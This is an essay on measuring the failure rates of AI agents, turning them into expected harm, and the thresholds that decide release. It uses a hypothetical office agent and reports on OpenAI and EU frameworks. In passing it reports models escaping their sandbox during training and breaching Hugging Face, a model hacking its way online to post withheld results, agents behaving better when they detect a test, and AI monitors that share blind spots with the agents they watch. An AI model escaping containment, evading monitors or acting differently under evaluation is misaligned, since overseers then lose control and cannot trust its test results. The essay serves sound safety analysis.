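The forecast assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test inputs from past use or a small beta test. This is reasonable for a chatbot whose users keep asking similar things, but much less so for an agent that gains new tools, because past records contain no jobs that use those tools and customers may give a more capable agent bigger jobs. OpenAI lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasonal shifts among the reasons old conversations may not match new ones.

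An agent's input also includes what its tools return. With the same mailbox, an agent might make a wrong payment once in 10,000 runs when the bank's system works normally, and once in 20 when it returns errors. The elicitation probabilities can therefore change suddenly even if the agent and its instructions stay the same. A mismatch of this kind caused most of the largest errors in Williams and colleagues' forecasts.

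The sample must also include the causes of the rare failures being forecast. Suppose one real mailbox in 50,000 contains two suppliers with identical names, and the agent pays the wrong one half the time. A sample of 1,000 mailboxes has a 2% chance of including such a case. If it doesn't, the ten highest scores all come from other causes of failure, and the line through them doesn't account for this one. On average, 100,000 mailboxes would contain two such cases and lead to one wrong payment. This problem can arise with any model, but an agent with many tools has more combinations in which it can occur.

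The third assumption is that nobody adapts their inputs to the model. It fails for any agent that reads mail or web pages from strangers, because a fraudster who finds wording that works can send it to every customer. Even small changes in wording can make a harmful reply much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. When asked for help spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to the original request, but a 19% chance with the riskiest rewording.

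The main problem with long runs is how much time and computing they take to test. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines 2,518 agent runs of up to 200 steps, in which one early error can compound across many later steps. The forecast can still work if p is the chance that a whole run fails. But no fixed sentence can serve as a proxy for a failed run, so testers have to measure p by repeating runs. Measuring probabilities near 0.01% with 30,000 runs for each of 1,000 mailboxes would take 30 million runs. If each run took ten minutes and 1,000 copies of the agent worked at once, the testing would take about seven months.

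Testers can reduce this work by dropping inputs that are clearly not among the ten riskiest, as Jones and colleagues suggest. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to use a few initial runs of each prompt to decide which prompts to run more times.

### Testing dangerous jobs more often

Testers can also look where they expect failures and then correct for having looked there. In stratified sampling, they divide real jobs into kinds, test the dangerous kinds more heavily, and weight each kind's failure rate by its share of real work. The office agent's testers could divide 400 runs like this, using a different job of the right kind for each run:

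| Kind of job | Share of real jobs | Runs | Failures | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice with new bank details | 0.1% | 100 | 20 | 0.02% |
| Clean-up of a folder holding the only copies | 0.02% | 100 | 100 | 0.02% |
| Everything else | 99.88% | 200 | 0 | 0% |

At the estimated failure rate of 0.04%, a random sample of 400 real jobs would have contained no failures about 85% of the time.

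The estimate could still be far too low, because zero failures in 200 ordinary jobs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5% in those jobs, nearly 40 times the total estimate. Stratified sampling measures known dangers precisely but does little to rule out unknown ones. Neyman allocation, the standard rule for dividing runs, gives each kind of job a number of runs proportional to its share of real work times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its failure rate. Even if ordinary jobs fail only once in 10,000 times, they should still get about 25 times as many runs as invoices with new bank details.

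Importance sampling generalises this idea by weighting each run by its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. Invoices with new bank details make up 0.1% of real jobs and 25% of the test, so each failure on one counts as 0.004 of a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that failures concentrate in certain regions of the input space, and its method repeatedly shifts sampling towards them. The method also mixes in inputs from the original distribution to keep the weights from becoming too large. If a tenth of all draws come from that distribution, no run can have a weight above ten.

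### Making the model fail more often

The same reweighting can apply to a model's outputs when the input stays fixed. Since Jones and colleagues' paper, much of the research has gone into measuring small elicitation probabilities this way. Angell and colleagues use activation steering to make a version of the model that misbehaves more often. They sample k replies from the altered model, and estimate the original model's chance of a harmful reply as

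(1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if a judge labels reply x harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the original model's probability of writing that reply, and Q(x) is the altered model's. A harmful reply that the original would write once in a million times and the altered model once in a thousand counts as 0.001 of a failure.

This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues then used such estimates to forecast the riskiest of a set of unseen requests, with good results. That test was fairly easy, however, because they split the reworded requests at random, so most of the unseen requests were new wordings of ones already in the sample. The unseen set was also only about 2.3 times as large as the sample. The models were open-weight and gave a single reply without reasoning first.

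*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* makes failures more frequent by reversing the effect of safety training. The method compares a model's word probabilities before and after that training, then shifts them back toward the earlier ones until failures are common enough to count. It then estimates the trained model's failure rate by either reweighting those failures or extrapolating from them. In one test, the failure was code whose running time leaks information when it compares two secret passwords. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling, and the method worked for rates as low as about one in 100,000.

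In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event. They tested the method on two small models, using events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average.

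Long agent runs are difficult for all methods that reweight outputs, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its tokens. If the original model is 1% more likely than the altered one to choose each token, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, and a single such run can dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues also warn about failures that the altered model rarely produces. Suppose the altered office agent nearly always fails by paying fraudsters, while the original more often fails by forwarding the payroll. The estimate will usually be too low, even though the weights in the sample may look stable.

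In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not an altered one, and direct more of their sampling to partial outputs that seem likely to end in the rare event. For the office agent, testers might pause a run once the agent has copied the new account number into a payment form, continue it ten times from that point, and count each continuation as a tenth of a run. This would require a simulated environment that can restore its exact state.

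### Why a found failure has no frequency

Red-teamers, who search deliberately for failures, usually can't reweight what they find to reflect how often it would happen in ordinary use. Suppose one spends a week rewriting an email until the office agent pays a fraudster. Each version depends on how the agent responded to earlier ones, and nobody can tell from the successful attack whether customers receive a similar email once in 1,000 jobs or once in a trillion. The success rate, one divided by the number of attempts, depends on the red-teamer's skill and persistence as much as on the agent's safety.

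*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between finding a failure and estimating its probability. A search can also miss a common failure by looking in the wrong place. But if criminals can run the same search, how often the attack appeared in past mail matters much less than how hard it is to find, and the week the red-teamer spent searching is useful evidence of that difficulty.

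### Two agents that fail in 1% of runs

Even an exact failure rate gives little information about the worst outcomes. The table compares two invented office agents by the share of runs that cause a loss of at least a given size.

| Loss of at least | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1% | 1% |
| $10,000 | 0% | 0.1% |
| $1,000,000 | 0% | 0.01% |

Suppose Agents A and B each fail in 1% of runs. At 10,000 jobs a day, Agent B causes a million-dollar loss about once a day, while Agent A never does. Testing each agent in 400 runs would produce about four failures per agent, with a 96% chance that none of Agent B's would be a million-dollar loss. Testers could therefore see little difference between the agents even if they recorded the severity of every failure.

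Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate this kind of table directly. They score the severity of each response and work towards the tail in stages. Suppose testers keep the worst tenth of their prompts, generate variations that are at least as bad, and do this three times. If 30% of the final set reaches the target severity, the estimated probability of reaching it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. The method needs only the model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. The researchers applied it to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models.

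The researchers' severity scores measure excessive length and repetition, which waste computing power but do little other harm. The prompts come from an artificial distribution built with a separate language model, and the probabilities changed substantially when the researchers used a different one. They therefore describe the results as "controlled reference measures" rather than as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

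The staged search needs a score that rises gradually towards the worst outcome. A reply can grow from 1,000 words to 2,000 and then 10,000, but an office agent may go straight from an ordinary payment to a ruinous one. Yang and colleagues cite the deletion of important data as an example of an event with no natural measure of progress. Mild failures may also have different causes from severe ones, so even a thousand misfiled drafts may not help estimate how often the agent will empty the company's account.

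## From a failure rate to expected harm

A company that knows how often its office agent fails in a test still doesn't know how much damage to expect from releasing it. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies that definition to AI. A failure rate doesn't measure severity, and it differs from the probability of harm because most real jobs never put the agent in a dangerous position, and a bank or a colleague may stop some of its mistakes before they hurt anyone.

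### Five factors

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate expected loss by multiplying the probability that a system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of that harm. A test measures failures only in hazardous situations, so for the office agent the chain needs two more factors:

expected harm = N × h × r × m × s

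- N is the number of tasks in a given period. The company can estimate it from sales plans or from use of the previous version.
- h is the share of those tasks that resemble the hazardous test scenarios. People can estimate it by reading a random sample of past jobs.
- r is the failure rate in those tasks, which comes from the test after correction for the judge's errors.
- m is the share of failures that safeguards miss. Testers can cause failures on purpose and count how many get through.
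- s is the average severity of the failures that get through, in money, lost hours or some other unit. Past losses and insurance claims are the usual evidence.

Usage figures can be mistaken for estimates of h. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent inside the company. Of these, 720 went beyond the agent's sandbox and so needed approval, and an AI reviewer refused seven of those. The resulting refusal rate of 0.07% is per action, not per task. It may include harmless actions, and it leaves out dangerous ones that the reviewer approved or never saw.

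Measuring m, the share of harm that a safeguard lets through, takes many staged failures. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a so far untested method for authorising AI systems, gives an invented example in which harm follows 12 of 40 failures without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The safeguard seems to let through about 4% of the harm, but the cautious estimate is 41%. That estimate divides the upper confidence bound on the harm rate with the safeguard by the lower bound on the rate without it.

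A company can also test its monitoring by replaying a real incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach through its new monitoring. In the replay, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. This is good evidence about one incident, but OpenAI already knew what that incident looked like, and a company can't estimate a miss rate from a single case.

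Each factor has to describe only the cases that remain after the previous one. Any safeguard that was on during the test has already lowered r, so m should cover only the other safeguards. If the bank blocks payments above $50,000, s is the average of the payments it lets through.

The chain also leaves out harm that involves no failure. Srivastava and Sah assume there is no such harm, but Srivastava later treats harm from correct behaviour and from misuse as separate pathways. An office agent that pays every genuine invoice as soon as it arrives, as instructed, could leave the company unable to pay its staff.

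### 1.3 harmful events or 15

Suppose the office agent will handle a million tasks a year, of which one in 1,000 is hazardous. Its corrected failure rate is 1.3%, and the safeguards miss a tenth of failures. The expected number of harmful events is

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.013 × 0.1 = 1.3

If each harmful event costs $20,000 on average, the expected loss is $26,000 a year. But if the judge catches only a fifth of failures, the same 3% of marked runs would mean a true failure rate of 15%. The same calculation then gives 15 harmful events and an expected loss of $300,000 a year.

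Whether 1.3 harmful events a year is a low risk depends partly on whether risk is measured per task or per year. The chance that any one task leads to harm is about one in 770,000, but the chance of at least one harmful event during the year is about 73%, if the events are independent. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) warns that this choice can make the same system look low-risk or high-risk under the Act.

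The next table changes one factor at a time. The range for the safeguards assumes that they missed 4 of 40 staged failures. The range for the hazardous share reflects how much managers' estimates might differ if none of them had counted.

| Factor | Plausible range | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 0.5–2 million | 0.65–2.6 |
| Share that are hazardous | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.13–13 |
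| Failure rate in hazardous tasks | 1.3–15% | 1.3–15 |
| Share of failures that safeguards miss | 4–23% | 0.5–3 |

The hazardous share, h, is the least certain factor here. Uncertainty about it changes the estimate by a factor of 100, compared with about 12 for the failure rate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends using such models to decide what to measure next. The company would learn more by reading 10,000 past jobs than by repeating its 400 test runs. If ten of those jobs were hazardous, the 95% interval for h would run from about 5 to 18 in 10,000, a factor of less than four.

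A cautious company might use the upper bound for the factor it is unsure about. Using the upper bounds for all four factors gives 690 harmful events, but this outcome is far less likely than any one of the bounds because all four factors would have to reach their upper bounds at once.

The calculation also assumes that hazardous tasks come in the same mix as the test scenarios. If they don't, the company needs to do the calculation separately for each hazard. If the clean-up that destroys the contracts comes up in one task in 5,000, that hazard alone causes 200 failures in a million tasks, and 20 harmful events if the safeguards miss a tenth of those failures.

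### When safeguards fail together

The company might add a second safeguard that also misses a tenth of failures, and expect the two together to miss 1%. Harmful events would fall from 1.3 to 0.13. This is right only if the second safeguard does as well on the failures that the first one missed as it does on the rest. Without evidence of that, the share p that both miss can lie anywhere in the range

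max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ p ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each misses alone. Srivastava recommends these bounds unless somebody has demonstrated independence. For two safeguards that each miss 10%, they run from 0% to 10%, so the second might add nothing.

Engineers call the problem common-cause failure. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warns that a hidden software defect can disable several redundant parts of a plant's safety system at once. In the standard beta-factor model for two safeguards, a share β of each one's misses comes from a cause that also defeats the other. If each safeguard misses a share p₀ of failures, both miss about βp₀ + (1 − β)²p₀². With p₀ = 10% and β of only 10%, both miss 1.8% of failures, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Adding a third or fourth safeguard exposed to the same cause can't bring that rate below βp₀, which is 1%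 here.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks that approve or block an agent's actions miss the same actions. On 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, two AI judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed rules that matched patterns in the text missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

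Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers, ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g), where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges counted as about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge as about 2.1. A safeguard's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to the others. When Yang improved the rules so that they missed a fifth fewer actions on their own, this did not help a stack of three judges, because the judges already caught every action that would have mattered.

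These figures come from a test in which nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks. The rules missed 53% of actions from unfamiliar fields. Yang also can't determine how much of the overlap arose because some actions are hard to judge. If the office agent's two safeguards overlapped as much as Yang's judges, the second would miss about half of what the first missed, and harmful events would fall to about 0.6, not 0.13.

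Using one model family for everything probably makes the overlap worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more mistakes when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as their capability rises. Mixing developers may have limited benefit, since Yang's main result didn't change with a judge from another vendor. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out that different families may share training sources, and advises assuming a high correlation within one family until data justify a lower figure.

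Suppose the office agent, the judge in the test and the monitor in use all come from one model family. The agent may pay a fraudster because it accepts "our bank has verified this change" as proof, and the monitor may approve the payment for the same reason. Less obviously, the judge can make the monitor look more reliable than it is. Suppose the agent fails on 150 of 1,000 hazardous tasks, and the judge detects 30 of those failures. The monitor misses 3 of those 30 and 96 of the 120 that the judge missed. Testers who check the monitor only on the failures that the judge detected will conclude that it misses 10%. Even if they correct the failure rate to 15%, they will expect 15 harmful events from these tasks instead of 99.

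### Whether any failure should block release

Some people would refuse to release an agent after a single failure in a high-stakes simulation. They assume that the scenario is realistic, the agent would repeat the behaviour in use, the harm would be irreversible, and no safeguard would stop it. If all four assumptions hold, releasing the agent will eventually cause irreversible harm.

The premise that test scenarios are realistic is the easiest to attack, because testers often build them to provoke failure, for example by breaking the safe tool and setting a deadline. But real events can be as odd as test scenarios. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased model that was told to keep its benchmark results private, but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. Fraudsters can also deliberately create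 the conditions that make an agent fail. These points defend a scenario only if somebody can explain how it would arise in the real world, which is easy for a forged invoice and much harder for some other scenarios.

One bad run may be a judge's false alarm or the result of an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool. Once a person has confirmed the failure from the transcript, calling it a fluke is a weak objection, because the released agent's output will vary in the same way. Testers can settle much of this by rerunning the scenario, since an agent that deletes the contracts in ten runs out of ten is clearly not failing by chance.

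The objection to irreversibility is that companies can undo most office mistakes. Banks recall payments, and backups restore files. However, somebody has to notice in time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) expresses severity as

magnitude × (1 − ψ), where ψ = P(detected in time) × P(remedied, if detected)

If the company notices half of its $20,000 wrong payments in time and recovers 60% of those, ψ is 0.3 and the average loss is $14,000. According to the same paper, a capable attacker hides the evidence, so recovery is least likely where the damage is greatest.

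The last premise is false as stated, because safeguards will usually stop some failures. A weaker version, that no safeguard stops all of them, is nearly always true, and the evidence on overlapping misses supports it. But with this weaker premise, the argument depends on how many failures get through, and it justifies blocking release over any failure at all only where a single event would be intolerable.

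So the argument is convincing for particular failures, whatever the overall rate. Its premises all hold when an agent deletes the only copy of a firm's contracts, but not all of them hold when it pays a $400 invoice twice.

### Whether contrived scenarios make a small rate tolerable

The opposing argument is that the scenarios are contrived, so the agent will fail less often in use than in the test, a small failure rate will cause little harm, and the company can tolerate that harm for the sake of the agent's benefits.

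The fact that testers contrived a scenario doesn't show that similar situations are rare. They invented the supplier's email, but companies do receive such emails. Anyone who assumes these situations are rare can be asked to estimate h, and a sample of past mail may well show that they are right.

The agent plausibly fails less often in use than in scenarios chosen for their difficulty. But the test can also understate the failure rate if the agent behaves better because it recognizes that it is being tested, or if the judge misses failures, so this assumption needs to be checked against real use.

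A small failure rate does not imply little harm when there are many tasks or when one cause affects many customers at once. Defenders of that inference have a good reply, which is to compare the agent with whatever it replaces. Srivastava counts only incremental loss, the loss with the agent minus the loss without it, which can be negative. If clerks would have paid 3% of the fraudulent invoices and the agent pays 1.3%, and the same safeguards apply to both, the company loses less money by releasing the agent. Few companies are likely to have the measured rate for clerks that this comparison needs.

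When the possible harm is severe, the weakest premise is that a small average harm is tolerable. The average can be small because a ruinous event is rare, and the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit, as when the agent leaks an employee's medical file. One can reply that the company should forbid the few acts that could ruin somebody and accept small errors in the rest. I find no good answer to this in either argument, but the company would then not be releasing the agent as tested.

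### Releasing with restrictions

Besides releasing the agent or refusing to, a company can change its permissions. OpenAI did something similar in its own research after the Hugging Face breach. It paused work in which models could run code or reach the internet, then restored more limited code execution and assessed workloads one by one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

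According to Srivastava, every such change creates a new claim that needs its own evidence. The old 3% applies to an agent with the old tools and limits.

| Restriction | Factor it mainly changes | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower tools | h, the hazardous share | Rerun the scenarios and look for other routes to the same harm |
| Spending limits | s, the severity | Try to exceed the limit directly and by splitting payments |
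| Confirmation before irreversible acts | m, the share missed | Plant bad requests among a normal day's approvals |
| Reversible actions only | s, the severity | Let the agent do damage, then time the discovery and repair |
| Staged release | N, the number of tasks | Read the hazardous jobs from each stage before the next |

Without the delete command, the agent might still lose the contracts by overwriting them or moving them to a folder that empties automatically every night. The testers should therefore check the final state of the drive and whether the agent can still finish its work.

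The payment software has to enforce the spending limit, so that nothing the agent writes can change it. With a limit of $1,000 per payment, 1.3 wrong payments a year would cost at most $1,300 a year. But an agent that meets a $20,000 invoice might split it into 20 payments, so the software also needs a daily limit for each supplier.

Confirmation works only while people read the requests. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, observe that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Trębacz and colleagues report a snapshot in which manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times in 10,000 actions, and they warn that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits. Asking only before irreversible actions reduces the interruptions, but the software has to recognise those actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that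 actions within the sandbox's limits proceed without review. An office agent with a similar boundary could delete the contracts from a folder it has permission to edit without asking anyone.

Allowing only reversible actions raises ψ, the chance of recovery. If payments wait a day before leaving the bank and the company notices 80% of the wrong ones by then, the average loss on a wrong $20,000 payment falls from $14,000 to $4,000. Some actions can't be made reversible. The agent can't recall a confidential file once a stranger has read it, so it would have to save outgoing mail as drafts instead of sending it.

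Staged release limits the total damage but leaves the risk per task unchanged. Srivastava therefore doesn't accept a cap on exposure as sufficient where a severe harm remains unresolved, and asks for a control outside the model that blocks that route to harm. The first stage can also hurt outsiders. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

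A first stage with no harmful events is weak evidence of safety. Over 10,000 tasks, the office agent would have a 99% chance of causing no harmful event if its failure rate in hazardous tasks is 1.3%, and an 86% chance if it is 15%. The company would learn much more by reviewing the ten or so hazardous tasks among them. It would get its first real estimate of h, and its chance of finding at least one failure, counting those that a safeguard stopped, would be about 12% at the lower failure rate and 80% at the higher one.

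## How low a failure rate must be: thresholds and release decisions

The company expects its office agent to cause 1.3 harmful events a year. To decide whether that is low enough, it needs an acceptance threshold, a level of failure or risk above which it won't release the agent. Companies and regulators use several kinds of threshold, which can lead to opposite decisions about the same agent.

### Five rules applied to one agent

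| Rule | Office agent's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At most one harmful event a year | 1.3 expected | Fails |
| No worse than the previous version | 3% of runs marked unsafe, down from 9% | Passes |
| No worse than a competent person | Pays 1.3% of fraudulent invoices, clerks pay 3% | Passes |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Another safeguard would cost about twice what it saves | Disputed |
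| Never delete the only copy of a file | Deleted the contracts in testing | Fails |

The company can write down a fixed limit before anyone has seen the results, which makes the limit hard to loosen when a product is nearly ready. But the company then has to show that the agent meets it. The estimate of 1.3 depends on what share of tasks are hazardous, which is uncertain, so honest testers could conclude that the agent is well below the limit or far above it.

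A comparison with the previous version avoids much of this problem. If customers use both versions in the same way and the judge treats them alike, the company only has to find out which fails less often, because the unknown share of hazardous tasks affects both equally. But the old version may never have been safe enough. Small declines can also add up. If each release fails 10% more often than the last, a difference too small for most tests to detect, the failure rate will be 2.6 times as high after ten releases. Customers also give a better agent more work, so total harm can rise even as the failure rate falls.

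Comparing the agent with a competent person takes into account that someone would have to pay the invoices without it. But even if a company has measured its clerks' failure rate and the agent matches it, the risks can differ. Ten clerks will fall for different tricks, whereas every copy of the agent may fall for the same one, so a fraudster who discovers it can use it on every customer that uses the agent.

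The standard "as low as reasonably practicable" comes from British safety law. Under a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling, an employer has to reduce a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a second safeguard would cut the office agent's harmful events from 1.3 to 0.6 a year, saving about $14,000, and would cost $30,000. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the rule might still require it, because a cost of about twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. The rule therefore pushes companies to keep improving even when they are already below a limit. However, the company usually knows the costs better than anyone else and can exaggerate them unless a regulator checks.

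A ban makes sense for harm that nobody can undo or compensate for, because it stops managers from accepting that harm in exchange for faster invoicing. No test can establish a failure rate of zero, so the company can only keep to the ban by making the act impossible, for example by keeping backups that the agent can't reach.

### Where other industries get their numbers

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, combines several of these rules in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats 1 in 1,000 as the highest annual risk of death that workers should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the highest that should be imposed on the public. It regards an annual risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, employers must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. It also proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people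 is intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from a rough calculation, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains in its guidance on the rule CS 25.1309. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them caused by the aircraft's own systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion hours.

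Aviation's fixed limit on catastrophic failures began as a comparison with earlier aircraft. Aircraft must also be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Less severe failures have looser limits of one in ten million flight hours for hazardous failures and one in 100,000 for major ones.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades equipment such as emergency shutdown systems by how often it fails when needed. The lowest grade, SIL 1, allows failure in 1% to just under 10% of demands, and the highest, SIL 4, allows it in one in 100,000 to just under one in 10,000. A safeguard that missed 10% of the office agent's failures would fall just short of SIL 1.

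Engineers in these fields can use such numbers because the hours and failures they count are clearly defined. Airlines log flight hours, and manufacturers have failure records for valves and sensors they have used for decades. If two components each fail once in 100,000 hours from unrelated causes, engineers can calculate that both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. An independent authority then checks the analysis before the aircraft carries passengers.

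AI agents mostly lack these advantages. A company can count its agent's tasks, but it rarely knows how many are hazardous. Each new model may behave differently, so the previous model's record is weaker evidence than a valve's record. The same weakness can cause both an agent and its monitor to fail. In most places, companies can release an agent without independent certification. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports.

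Software is the part of an aircraft that most resembles an agent. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires development and testing steps that become stricter as the possible harm increases, rather than using a failure rate. IEC 61508 takes a similar approach, and Littlewood and Strigini's argument about the limits of testing helps explain why. These methods are hard to apply to a language model because no inspector can trace its decisions through written code back to a requirement. The standards could apply to conventional software around the agent, such as a program that blocks payments to unlisted accounts.

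### Proposals for AI, and whether the estimates can bind anyone

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made an early proposal for limits of this kind in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. A limit might state that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds, because the limits refer directly to harm, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

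*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) turns an acceptable level of risk into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for a sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and one for the safeguards. If the score passes the first threshold, the safeguards must reach the second. For the office agent, a company might decide that once the failure rate on hazardous tasks exceeds 1%, the safeguards must stop at least 95% of failures. Under the cautious bounds in Srivastava's *R-BED*, a company with little evidence about a safeguard can claim only a small reduction in risk from it.

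People who favour numerical limits argue that every release accepts some probability of harm, and that a company which refuses to state a limit has accepted an unknown amount. Writing the limit down before the test lets others challenge it and makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that any result is good enough. Sceptics reply that a made-up number is worse than none because it looks like a measurement, and that a company that wants to release a product can adjust five uncertain factors in the estimate until it falls below the limit.

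Which side is right depends on the limit. In the office agent's calculation, changing one factor at a time gave estimates of 0.13 to 15 harmful events a year. This range is too wide to show whether the agent meets a limit of one event a year, but it gives reasonable support for meeting a limit of 50. A numerical limit can therefore guide a decision when it is far outside the plausible range.

Limits on rare disasters are much harder to verify by testing. Suppose the company applied a limit like Britain's, of one disaster in 5,000 years, to an agent handling a million tasks a year. The agent could then cause at most one disaster in five billion tasks. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about 15 billion independent runs without a disaster. Koessler and colleagues' reliance on capability thresholds is more practical for such harms, because testers can often establish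 whether a model has a dangerous ability.

### What the rules require

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, such as finding and exploiting unknown security flaws without help, while a failure-rate threshold concerns how often it does something it shouldn't. An agent too weak to hack anyone might still send money to every fraudster who contacts it. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer usually has to add safeguards but can still release it.

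OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with additional safeguards.

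The framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Wrong payments by an office agent would probably not qualify, so the framework gives little help with most of the failures that agent tests count.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide which safeguards are sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leaders can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk doesn't increase. Adjusting requirements in response to a competitor defeats much of the purpose of setting a limit in advance. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI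 To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company announced it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU AI Act. It covers systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, justify which tiers are acceptable, and allow a safety margin. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The tiers may also refer to what a model tends to do, so a company could include a maximum failure rate but doesn't have to.

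OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 to show how its practices fit the EU code and California's law on advanced AI. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the document defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in one incident. As reported, the definition sets a severity but no frequency. The British regulator, which also singles out accidents with 50 deaths, specifies how often such an accident would have to happen to be intolerable.

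Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", a governance body must approve the argument that its safeguards are adequate before general release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the versions in force until early 2026, also tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. Neither these documents nor the EU code gives a maximum failure rate for an agent, and OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't set one either.

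### GPT-6 Astra's 3%

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published results from tests much like the office agent's. Astra worked in realistic email, browser, sales and project-management applications, where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions made mistakes easy. Every task could be completed safely. Under the default settings, which include instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate of misaligned outcomes was 3.0%.

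| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned outcomes in workplace tasks, without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
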